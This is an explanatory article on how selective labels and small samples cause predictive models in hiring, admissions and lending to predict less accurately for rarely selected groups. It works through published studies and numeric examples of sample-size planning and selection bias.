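# Predicting outcomes for groups that are rarely hired, admitted or approved: small samples and missing outcomes

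## How selection leaves few recorded outcomes for some groups

In hiring, college admissions and lending, a predictive model estimates a later result, such as job performance, grades or loan repayment, from what an organisation knows about an applicant at the time of a decision. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a 2020 industry survey in which 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict how well workers would fit. Colleges have adopted such tools more slowly. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studies a selective US university where models trained on past admissions data helped reviewers decide where to focus their limited attention, while staff still made the final decisions.

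Organisations can usually train these models only on people they selected, because nobody finds out how the others would have done. A group they seldom select therefore contributes few recorded outcomes, and the model often predicts less accurately for that group than for others. The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in how well a model predicts their outcomes.

### Training on past cases

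To build a model, an analyst needs past cases that include both the details known when the person applied and the later result, called the recorded outcome or, in machine learning, the label. A program then searches for the formula whose predictions come closest, on average, to the recorded outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, the program gives each detail a numerical weight, adds the weights that apply to a person and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst keeps some past cases out of the search and tests the finished formula on them, because a formula can match the cases it was built from partly by luck.

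Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. They compare the procedure with training a face recognition program on photographs with and without faces. Anybody can tell whether a photograph contains a face, but when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that defendant would have come back.

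### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

The same thing happens when a lender refuses a loan or an employer turns down a candidate. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this situation its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded, so the people with recorded outcomes are not a random sample of applicants. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least 1983. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, and estimates of how well a diagnostic method works then come from those patients alone.

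Outcomes are often missing for most applicants. Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 loan applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Of these, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. The other 337,277 applications (86%) have no repayment outcome. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13,092 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, with grades for only the 2,159 people who attended, about one in six. Some of the missing grades belong to applicants who were admitted but went elsewhere, so applicants' choices as well as the programme's determine whose grades are recorded.

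The organisation wants predictions for everyone who applies. Here x is an applicant's details, y is the outcome, and s is 1 for a selected applicant and 0 for a rejected one. Training finds a formula f that makes the average error between f(x) and y small among people with s = 1. The organisation then computes f(x) for all applicants, including those from groups that were rarely selected before. A small average error among selected applicants does not guarantee a small average error among all applicants.

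The organisation also cannot easily check whether its refusals were right. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan and the model predicted default, the company could check the repayment records to see which was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there were no repayment records to check. D'Amour adds that the lender loses money on a bad loan and can see the loss in its accounts, while the harm to a refused applicant who would have repaid is not recorded.

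A model that makes or guides decisions also shapes its own later training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle. A decision-maker publishes a model, applicants arrive, and the model scores each one. The decision-maker accepts those who score at or above a threshold and sees outcomes only for them. If the decision-maker retrains on those outcomes, a group that scored low in one round supplies little evidence for the next, even if the low scores were mistaken.

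### A hiring funnel with real counts

Li and colleagues obtained a Fortune 500 company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters read each application and decided whom to interview, and the firm made offers to some of the people interviewed. The outcome in this study is whether the firm would hire a person if it interviewed them, so everyone interviewed has a recorded outcome, which is good if they were hired and bad if they were not.

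| Stage | All applications | Black and Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 88,666 | about 11,500 (13%) |
| Interviewed, so outcome recorded | 4,892 | about 460 (9.4%) |
| Hired, the good outcome | about 532 | fewer than about 27 (under 5%) |

The firm hired 0.6% of its 88,666 applicants, or about 532 people. Black and Hispanic applicants made up under 5% of hires, which is at most about 27 people. Both rates are rounded. A hiring rate that rounds to 0.6% could be anywhere from 0.55% to 0.65%, which puts the number of hires between 488 and 576 and the ceiling for Black and Hispanic hires between 24 and 29. The published interview rate of 5.4% gives 4,788 interviews, slightly fewer than the 4,892 found by adding the counts for the two halves of the study (2,617 and 2,275). The table also uses the 9.4% share from 2018 and 2019 for the earlier years, on the assumption that it was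 the same then.

The number in the last row is small because Black and Hispanic people made up only 13% of applicants and the firm hired them at a below-average rate. At the firm's average rate, it would have hired about 69 of them, but it hired fewer than 27. Women made up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires, so selection did little to limit what the firm could learn about them. From here on, a *rarely selected group* is one whose members make up a small share of the people with recorded outcomes, whatever their share of applicants.

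A model that must separate future hires from other interviewees needs examples of both, so the 460 interviews are less useful than their number suggests when only 27 led to hires. Sorting those hires by three yes-or-no details, such as a master's degree, an employee referral and an internship, would leave between three and four people on average in each of the eight resulting categories. A firm that wanted to predict job performance, which is arguably what it cares about, would have even less data. Of the 48,719 applicants in the 2016–2017 data, only 296 had performance ratings. If Black and Hispanic workers were under 5% of those 296, as they were of hires overall, the model would have fewer than 15 examples from these groups.

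Some firms avoid the shortage of outcomes by changing the label. They train the model to predict the recruiter's interview decision, which exists for every applicant, or they count everyone without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both approaches for confusing a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. If recruiters used to pass over good candidates from some group, a model trained this way would also pass over them and still appear accurate.

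### Measures of accuracy

People compare models using several measures of accuracy, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. In a hypothetical example, five applicants have been interviewed.

| Applicant | Predicted chance of being hired | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | hired |
| B | 0.6 | not hired |
| C | 0.5 | hired |
| D | 0.3 | not hired |
| E | 0.1 | not hired |

*Squared error* is the gap between prediction and outcome, multiplied by itself, with a good outcome counted as 1 and a bad one as 0. A's gap is 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04, and B's gap is 0.6, which gives 0.36. The average over all five people is 0.15. A lower average is better, but the number means little without a comparison. Two of the five people succeeded, so a formula that gave everyone a 0.4 chance would have an average squared error of 0.24.

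*AUC* (area under the curve) measures only how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gives a random person with a good outcome a higher score than a random person with a bad one. The example has two hires and three non-hires, which makes six pairs. The model ranks the hire higher in every pair except one, where it puts B above C, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first model that Li and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.64, so in 64% of pairs it ranked the hired interviewee above the one the firm did not hire. That figure covers interviewed applicants and doesn't measure how well the model would rank the other 95%.

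The *true positive rate* is the share of people with good outcomes whom the model would select, and it depends on the organisation's cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.55, the model selects A and B but misses C, one of the two people who succeeded, so the rate is 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 raises the rate to 100%. When a group has a low true positive rate, its capable members lose opportunities that equally capable people in other groups receive. Selective labels make this rate particularly hard to compute because good applicants whom the organisation turned away are not counted.

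*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual rates. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 100 borrowers a 20% chance of default. If about 20 of them default, the model is calibrated at that level; if 35 do, it understates the risk. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving all five predictions in the table would leave the order of the applicants, and hence the AUC, unchanged, but would make the predicted chances far too low on average. The formula that gave everybody 0.4 matches the overall rate exactly but doesn't distinguish higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones.

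Analysts often check calibration group by group. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) does this for the SAT and ACT, the two main US college entrance tests, at several very selective colleges. Among students with the same test score, first-year grades were close across backgrounds, and students from less advantaged backgrounds did no better than their scores predicted. The comparison covers only students who enrolled, so it cannot show directly whether the same would be true of the applicants these colleges rejected.

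### Few, unrepresentative or uninformative

When a model predicts poorly for a rarely selected group, blaming only a shortage of data conflates three problems that have different remedies.

Too few outcomes make the model unstable. If the firm had interviewed a different few hundred Black and Hispanic applicants, chosen in the same way, the program would have learned different weights and made different predictions. This part of the prediction error is small-sample error, which statisticians call variance. It shrinks as outcomes accumulate, and it would be present even if the firm had picked its interviewees by lottery.

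Unrepresentative outcomes can mislead no matter how many are recorded. Mansouri gives an example in which all the applicants look identical on paper, 25% of them have recorded outcomes, and half of those outcomes are good. The outcomes of the remaining 75% are unknown. If all of them would have failed, the true success rate is 12.5%; if all would have succeeded, it is 87.5%. More records from the same selection process would make the 50% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but a milder version of the problem, selection on unrecorded information, arises whenever the decision-maker relied on something that the data do not contain, such as a warm phone call from a former employer. Li and colleagues were less worried about this than they would have been in many other settings, because the firm's recruiters never met applicants at this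 stage and worked from nearly the same information that the researchers had.

Records may also contain less useful information about some people than about others. Gaebler and colleagues estimated that, across the whole applicant pool, past grades alone accounted for 8% of the variation in students' marks in first-semester economics and statistics. Adding scores from the GRE, a US test for graduate admission, raised that to 31%. Among enrolled students, the shares were 5% and 25%. Past grades predict weakly partly because the same average means different things at different universities. Adding measures of each university's strength to past grades, without any test score, raised the share for the applicant pool from 8% to 18%. So if one group's applicants mostly come from universities whose strength the admissions office cannot judge, or mostly apply without scores, predictions about them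 will be weaker. That would hold even if the group had as many recorded outcomes as everyone else and those outcomes came from a fair sample.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, express part of this distinction as a formula. For two groups, numbered 0 and 1,

accuracy gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N is noise, the error that would remain even with the best possible formula for the available details; B is bias, the error from a formula that systematically misses the true pattern; and V is variance. A difference in sample size can produce a difference in V. Less informative records show up in N, and there the result is strict: if noise differs between the groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without more information about each person, unless it accepts extra bias or variance. The formula has no separate term for unrepresentative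 outcomes. An analyst who applies it to the selected applicants alone is splitting up the gap among those people, which may differ from the gap among all who applied.

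## Estimate how much error a small sample causes

Suppose that the recorded outcomes for each group are a fair sample of the outcomes all its applicants would have had. Real selection rarely produces such a sample, but the assumption isolates the error caused by small numbers alone. An analyst can estimate this error before fitting a model, using the number of recorded outcomes, the number of details the model will include and how noisy the outcome is.

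### The error that estimation adds

A linear model predicts a numerical outcome, such as first-year grades, with a weighted sum of an applicant's details. The noise variance, σ², is the average squared error that remains with the best possible weights. Those weights are unknown, so the standard method, least squares, estimates them by choosing the weights with the smallest squared error on the n recorded outcomes. The estimates differ from the best weights by chance, which raises the average squared error on new applicants above σ² by an amount called the excess error.

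Its size follows from a familiar fact: the average of n noisy measurements has a variance of σ²/n. An estimated weight behaves much like such an average. If the details are uncorrelated, and the analyst has rescaled each one to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each weight has an average squared error of about σ²/n. A prediction multiplies that weight by the applicant's value for the detail, and the square of that value averages 1. So each weight contributes about σ²/n to the squared error of the prediction, and d weights contribute

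excess squared error ≈ σ²d/n.

Correlated details give the same answer, because an analyst can recombine them into uncorrelated ones without changing the predictions of least squares. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the true relationship is linear, no method can guarantee a smaller excess error than least squares for every possible set of true weights. If the details follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that guaranteed error is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1). Under any other distribution, it is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1). The simple formula therefore underestimates the error, slightly when n is much larger than d and badly when it is not.

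If a model uses 20 details, its excess error for a group with 5,000 recorded outcomes is 20/5,000, or 0.4% of the noise variance. For a group with 150 outcomes, it is 20/150, or 13%, and the exact formula for normally distributed details gives 15.5%.

An extra 13% can greatly reduce how much a model explains, because noise makes up most of the variation in outcomes such as grades. Suppose the best formula would explain 25% of the variation in both groups, and noise the other 75%. The excess error in the smaller group is then 13% of 75%, or about 10% of the total variation, so the fitted model explains only 15%. In the larger group it explains 24.7%. The two groups are equally predictable in principle, so this gap comes entirely from sample size.

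These are averages over a whole group, and the error is larger for some members. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, use a version of the formula for one person, which replaces d with a number that depends on that person's characteristics. The number is large for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, and its average over the population is d. One example is a model that predicts children's lung capacity from age, height and sex. Under existing guidance, the minimum sample was 237 children, which gave 95% confidence intervals with an average width of 0.206 litres. Keeping every child's interval to 0.3 litres or less required 694 children.

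### Why the rarer outcome sets the limit

When a yes-or-no outcome is rare, the number of people overstates the amount of data. In logistic regression, a person whose chance of success is p adds to the precision of the weights in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone with an even chance and 0.0475 for someone with a 5% chance. If success is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the total over n people is close to np, the expected number of successes. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that, as an outcome becomes rare, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rare events, however many common ones the data contain. The same applies when the rare outcome is a failure, as for a lender with thousands of repaid loans and a few dozen defaults.

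The Fortune 500 firm studied by Li and colleagues interviewed about 460 Black and Hispanic applicants and hired at most about 27 of them. Its other 4,432 interviews led to about 505 hires. One measure of the information in each group's outcomes is the number of interviews multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share hired. This gives 25 for Black and Hispanic applicants, using 27 hires, and 447 for everyone else. By this measure, the firm had about an eighteenth as much information on Black and Hispanic applicants as on everyone else, although it interviewed about a tenth as many.

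Rarity also affects what counts as a large error. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), a study of surgical patients, uses a published planning formula:

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln d − ln m) / 0.544]

Here φ is the share of people with the outcome, d is the number of details and m is the average gap between predicted and true probabilities that the analyst will accept. With 20 details and an acceptable gap of 5 percentage points, the required sample is about 1,117 people if half of them have the outcome and about 407 if 6% do. The smaller requirement is not an advantage, because a 5-point error is nearly as large as the 6% rate itself. At that rate, cutting the acceptable gap to 1 point raises the requirement to about 7,800 people.

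### What a pooled model does instead

An organisation with 150 outcomes for one group and 5,000 for another will often fit a single pooled model to both groups. Estimating the weights then adds very little error, because the model uses all 5,150 outcomes. But if the best weights differ between the groups, the pooled weights are a compromise.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney write out this compromise for a linear model in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025, revised October 2026). When the details vary to the same extent in both groups, each weight in the compromise is an average of the two groups' own weights. An ordinary pooled fit counts each group in proportion to its share of the records, which for the smaller group here is 150/5,150, or 2.9%. If the right weight for work experience is 1 in the larger group and 0 in the smaller, the pooled model gives it 0.97. A group whose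 details vary more pulls the average further towards its own weights, because a mistaken weight causes more squared error there.

An analyst can add terms that apply only to the smaller group, but many fitting methods penalise complexity and may remove them. The lasso, for example, minimises the average squared error plus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. Suppose the penalty rate is 0.02 and the correct weight on some detail is 0.3. If the pattern holds for everyone, the lasso shrinks the weight only slightly, to 0.3 − 0.02/2 = 0.29. If the pattern holds only in a group with a share w of the records, fitting it improves the average error by only w times as much, while the penalty stays the same. The weight becomes 0.3 − 0.02/(2w), or zero if that is negative. At a share of 2.9% it is negative, so the model omits the pattern. Many programs first rescale every term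 to the same spread, which reduces the shrinkage and would leave a weight of 0.24 in this example.

### When a separate model wins

The choice between the two models is a choice between two errors. A separate model for the smaller group has an excess error of about σ²d/n. The pooled model has a misfit, M, which is the average squared difference between its predictions for the group and those of the group's own best linear model. More data from the larger group will not reduce M. The separate model wins when σ²d/n is less than M, which means when

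n > σ²d/M.

With a noise variance of 1, 20 details and a misfit of 0.05, the break-even size is 1 × 20/0.05 = 400 outcomes.

| Outcomes in the group | Excess error, separate model | Exact figure, normal details | Misfit, pooled model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.05 | pooled |
| 150 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 | pooled |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about equal |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | separate |
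| 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.05 | separate |

The pooled model also has estimation error, about 0.004 here. Accounting for this lowers the break-even size to about 370. Using the exact formula for the separate model then raises it to about 390, so the two refinements nearly cancel out.

The break-even size is much more sensitive to the misfit M and the number of details d. It would be 2,000 with a misfit of 0.01 and 100 with a misfit of 0.2. Cutting the separate model from 20 details to 5 would also lower it to 100, if the other 15 added nothing to the predictions. With 150 outcomes and a misfit of 0.05, the pooled model predicts better for the group than a separate model with all 20 details, even though the pooled model is wrong about the group.

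M is hard to estimate when the decision is close. An analyst can fit both models and average the squared difference between their predictions for the group, but that average includes the separate model's estimation error, so the analyst has to subtract σ²d/n. With 150 outcomes and a true misfit of 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so 150 outcomes are too few to tell reliably whether the pooled model fits the group well or badly. The analyst can also choose partial pooling, which lies between the two models and is covered in a later section.

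### One model that must serve two groups

Fallah and colleagues note that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups, and that employers typically apply one screening model to everybody. They study how limited data affect a single linear model that serves two groups, red and blue. Each group has its own best weights, noise and spread in people's details.

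The model's designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and tries to minimise λ times the red group's squared error plus (1 − λ) times the blue group's. A designer who wants the lowest average error in a population that is 90% red could set λ to 0.9. Setting it to 0.5 weights the two groups' errors equally. With unlimited data and similar noise in the two groups, moving λ from 0 to 1 traces a frontier along which one group's error can fall only if the other's rises.

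Estimation error can be larger for one group even when each group supplies the same number of outcomes. Both groups receive predictions from the same mistaken weights, and the mistakes matter more for the group whose details vary more. In one simulation, Fallah and colleagues drew 30 outcomes from each group for a model with 15 details, and made the blue group's details 2.5 times as spread out as the red group's. Estimation raised the blue group's error more. In theory, if the designer knows the spreads in advance, the expected increase for the blue group is 2.5², or 6.25, times the increase for the red group. In another simulation, the spreads were equal but the red group supplied 50 outcomes and the blue group 30, and the two errors rose by about the same amount. So when a group fares worse under a shared model, a shortage of its data may have harmed it mainly by giving it little influence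 on the shared weights.

Estimation can also move the model away from the trade-off its designer wanted. The target weights minimize the combined error, so a small mistake in estimating them barely raises it. But they don't minimize either group's own error, so the same mistake can noticeably raise one group's error while lowering the other's. A designer who checks only the combined error could miss this change. In large samples, under fairly simple conditions, each group has close to an even chance of ending up with a lower error than it would have had at the target weights. In simulations, when the designer chose a λ near 0 or 1, the fitted model landed nearer the middle of the frontier, as if the designer had chosen a more even balance.

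The same analysis yields a rule for dividing a fixed budget of outcomes. In the simplest case, where every detail within a group has the same spread and the details are uncorrelated, it is

n(red)/n(blue) = [λ × σ(red) × ρ(red)] / [(1 − λ) × σ(blue) × ρ(blue)],

where σ is the standard deviation of a group's noise and ρ is the spread of its details. Suppose a lender can afford 600 outcomes, cares equally about both groups and finds the same spread in each, but repayment is 1.5 times as noisy in the blue group. The rule assigns 360 outcomes to the blue group and 240 to the red. In a simulation with other settings, the rule put the best red share at 73%, and the lowest error occurred at 71%.

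This rule assumes that the designer already knows how the details vary in each group. Lenders and employers often do, because they hold application forms for everyone, including the people they rejected. Fallah and colleagues show that a designer with this knowledge should fit least squares within each group, then combine the two sets of weights using the spreads from the full applicant pool. A designer without it must estimate the spreads from the same small samples, which adds an error that grows with the difference between the groups' best weights. This added error is smallest when the samples are equal, so the more the groups differ, the closer the best division gets to an equal split. Both rules minimise upper limits on the error, not the error itself, and assume that an outcome costs the same to collect from either group.

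A designer can collect extra outcomes from a group and still choose any value for the group's importance, λ. An ordinary pooled fit instead sets λ equal to the group's share of the sample.

### Predictions that change with the sample

Small-sample error can change the decision about an individual applicant. Suppose an applicant to one of the earlier groups, which have 5,000 and 150 outcomes, has typical details and would score 0.2 above the cut-off under the best weights. With a noise variance of 1, the fitted score in the larger group varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √0.004, or about 0.06, and falls below the cut-off in fewer than one sample in a thousand. In the smaller group, scored by a separate model, the standard deviation is √0.133, or about 0.37, and a similar applicant's score falls below the cut-off in about 29% of samples.

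An organisation has only one sample, but it can simulate others by resampling. The analyst sets some people aside, then draws a new training set of the original size from the remaining records, with repeats allowed, refits the model and predicts outcomes for the people set aside. Repeating the draw, refit and prediction about 100 times gives a set of predictions for each person. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this with logistic regression on COMPAS, a widely used dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. All 100 models classified one defendant the same way but split evenly on another.

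They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B models produce B₁ positive decisions and B₀ negative ones, self-consistency equals 1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)]. When 80 of 100 models approve an applicant and 20 do not, it is 0.68. It is about 0.5 when the models split evenly and 1 when they all agree. With random forests, which average many decision trees, about half of the people tested in COMPAS scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5.

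Predictions were not always less stable for the smaller group. Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in stability by race in COMPAS. In Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, decisions were less stable for men, who make up most of the dataset. Decisions flip most easily for people near the cut-off, so they can be less stable for a large group with many members there than for a small group with few. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since 100 models can all make the same mistake.

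### Planning a sample size

Medical statisticians have turned these ideas into planning methods that an employer or lender could use. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) start with a list of details about each person, data showing how those details occur together, and a plausible logistic model. They use these to calculate how much information an average record provides, and then the 95% interval around any person's predicted risk at any given sample size.

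One of their examples is a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no details, with an overall risk of 5.9% and an AUC of 0.77. Under earlier criteria, which aim for good performance across the whole population, this model needs data on at least 453 people, of whom 27 would develop ulcers. The hiring firm's records on Black and Hispanic applicants nearly match those numbers, with 460 interviews and 27 or fewer hires, so by that standard they could support a model with about three details. Even three may be too many, because the first model Li and colleagues trained had an AUC of only 0.64, and outcomes that are harder to predict require larger samples.

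Some individual predictions are still vague at the minimum sample size. With 453 patients, people with a true risk of 49%, whose combination of details was uncommon, had an interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing everyone's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a 6% risk, every risk between 28% and 70% leads to the same treatment. With a 20% cut-off, the people of most concern had a true risk of 13%, and Riley and colleagues calculated that 1,224 patients would narrow these people's interval to 15 points.

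They also compared ethnic groups, using intensive-care data to predict kidney injury. White patients made up 72% of the data and Asian patients about 2%. With ethnicity in the model and a sample of 795 patients, the intervals averaged 13 percentage points for White patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The overall average, 17 points, doesn't show how much wider the intervals were for the smaller groups. Without ethnicity in the model, and with 511 patients, the intervals averaged 17 points for both White and Asian patients. But these intervals measure only small-sample error. If ethnicity helps to predict the outcome, a pooled model that leaves it out will also fit some groups poorly, and the intervals don't include that error.

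For methods other than regression, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formulas with simulation. The analyst writes down a plausible true model, generates a large artificial population from it, draws a training sample of the planned size, fits the chosen method and tests it on the population. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows how much accuracy the method loses by training on a sample of that size, and how much the result varies by chance from sample to sample. The paper's example predicts complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, from nine predictors. The assumed true model had an AUC of 0.76.

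| Method | AUC, 75 women | AUC, 456 women | Average interval width, 75 women | Average interval width, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 66 points | 25 points |
| Ridge (penalises squared weights) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 42 points | 22 points |
| Lasso | 0.65 | 0.74 | 47 points | 24 points |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 | 42 points | 21 points |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 | 57 points | 52 points |
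| Boosted deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 | 88 points | 88 points |

Boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, did worst at both sizes. The comparison favours regression somewhat, because the assumed true model was a logistic regression. Narrow intervals also don't guarantee accurate predictions. With 456 women, the shallow forest had the narrowest intervals, but its predictions missed the true risk by 9 points on average, compared with 5 for logistic regression. With 75 women, the lasso's AUC sometimes fell to 0.5, which happens when the penalty removes every predictor and everyone receives the same prediction.

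An employer or lender could run the same simulation on its own applicant pool, giving each group the number of recorded outcomes it has and reporting the results by group. It would need to look at the spread of results as well as the average. In the pre-eclampsia example, the recommended minimum for ordinary logistic regression was 456 women. Riley and colleagues checked the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate. With 456 women, a Bayesian version of ridge regression had an average slope of 1, but only a 70% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in any one sample. Raising that chance to 90% took about 1,000 women, and they warn that stable predictions for every subgroup may take more.

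## Work out how selection distorts what the model learns

Recruiters, admissions officers and lenders choose the people they expect to do well, so a group's recorded outcomes are not a representative sample of its applicants. The sample-size estimates above do not account for this selection, and more records from the same process will not remove the errors it causes.

### Applicants unlike anyone selected

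Suppose a firm has interviewed only people with at least five years' experience. It hired 40% of the interviewees with five years and 50% of those with ten. A straight line through these two points gives 30% for an applicant with no experience. The true rate could be 10%, or 40% if experience matters only after the fifth year, and the firm's records would be the same either way. These records lack overlap, the condition that every kind of applicant had some chance of being selected. Where overlap fails, the prediction depends on the type of model the analyst chose. A linear model continues its line, while a decision tree repeats the value from the nearest range that has data.

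Overlap can also fail for one group while holding for applicants as a whole. If the firm interviewed inexperienced people from group A but none from group B, a pooled model will apply group A's pattern to both. That may be a reasonable guess, but the firm has no outcomes for inexperienced people from group B to check it against.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels make this failure likely, because decision-makers' predictions of people's outcomes determine whose outcomes are observed. Cases every expert would reject never enter the training data. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the court may have no record of how such defendants behave on release. Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples,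 such as reweighting, do not help because they need at least a few selected people of each kind.

Analysts can look for the problem by modelling the selection decision, which exists for every applicant. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The records covered 83,311 referrals, but the models used only the first one for each of 47,305 children. Staff decided which referrals to investigate, and the outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. One model predicted the staff's decision, and another, trained only on investigated cases, predicted placement. The placement model predicted low risk for the referrals that, according to the first model, staff were almost certain to screen out.

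The researchers then altered the data to imitate much stricter staff. They counted a referral as screened out, with no later placement, unless its predicted chance of investigation exceeded 90%. This time, the placement model overestimated the risk for screened-out referrals. Tests on the investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem.

An employer or lender could run the same check by counting the applicants in each group whose predicted chance of selection was close to zero. The threshold should depend on how selective the organisation is. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 5%, but the Fortune 500 firm described earlier interviewed only about 5% of its applicants, so that threshold would flag many people who closely resembled someone it had interviewed.

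De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where they agree. They add the cases that staff almost always reject to the training data, labelled with the outcome that staff expected. This works if agreement reflects knowledge. They left for later research the case in which experts agree because they share a misconception, which may be true in an organisation that has rarely selected a group.

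### A private signal

Even with overlap, selection can mislead a model if decision-makers used information the data do not contain. Suppose 1,000 applicants from each of two groups have the same resume score, and half of each group are strong, meaning they would succeed if hired. Recruiters accept everyone in group A. In group B they accept only people who make a good impression on the phone, which the data do not record. About 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones make a good impression.

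In group B the recruiters therefore accept 400 of the 500 strong applicants and 100 of the 500 weak ones. Of the 500 people accepted, 80% succeed. A model trained on accepted applicants predicts an 80% success rate for group B, whose true rate is 50%. The model is also trained on half as many cases from group B as from group A.

An analyst might try to use all 2,000 applicants by coding the rejected ones as failures. Group B then has 400 successes among 1,000 people, so the estimate is 40%. This is too low because 100 strong applicants are counted as failures.

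| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using accepted applicants only | 50% | 80% |
| Success, coding rejected applicants as failures | 50% | 40% |
| The recruiters' decision | 100% | 50% |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

The size of each error depends on how well the recruiters' signal predicts success. If the signal were perfect, everyone they rejected would have failed, so coding rejected applicants as failures would give the correct 50%, while the model trained on accepted applicants would predict 100%. If the signal were worthless, the accepted applicants would be a fair sample and would give the correct 50%, while coding the rest as failures would give 25%. Coding rejected applicants as failures therefore assumes that recruiters never turned away anyone who would have succeeded.

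### When a model reverses human bias and when it copies it

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) prove a general version of this result. They imagine a manager who accurately estimates each applicant's productivity from all available information, including details missing from the data. The manager hires people from one group if the estimate reaches a threshold c, and people from the other only if it reaches c + τ, where τ measures the manager's bias against the second group.

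The recruiters in the example fit this description. A group B applicant has an 80% chance of success after making a good impression and a 20% chance after making a bad one. With a threshold below 20%, the recruiters would accept everybody. If they raised it to, say, 50% for group B alone, they would reject every group B applicant who made a bad impression. The prediction based on accepted applicants would then rise from 50% to 80%. The estimate with rejections counted as failures would fall from 50% to 40%, and the predicted chance of acceptance would fall from 100% to 50%.

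Rambachan and Roth show that, under their assumptions, as τ grows, a model trained on the outcomes of selected people predicts the same or better results for the disfavoured group. They call this bias reversal. If the model instead predicts the human decision, or treats rejected people as failures, its predictions for that group stay the same or get worse, so it copies the bias. The theorem also applies to favouritism. When a college lowers its threshold for a group, it admits more people whose unrecorded qualities are ordinary, and a model trained on their grades predicts lower grades for the group's other applicants.

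Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of New York City police stops from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches. Their model predicted whether a search would find contraband. Unlike bias in hiring, police bias leads to more recorded outcomes for the disfavoured group, because its members are searched more often, but the same reasoning applies. Rambachan and Roth hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, to act as unrecorded information. They then created different degrees of bias against African Americans artificially, by removing selected searches from the real records to make each training set. As the bias increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. The models trained on the decision to search, or on data that treated people who were not searched as carrying nothing, placed more of them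 there.

A prediction that favours a group can still harm the organisation that uses it. If the firm in the example hires from group B expecting 80% to succeed, half of those hires will fail. A lender in the same position would make loans that many borrowers could not repay.

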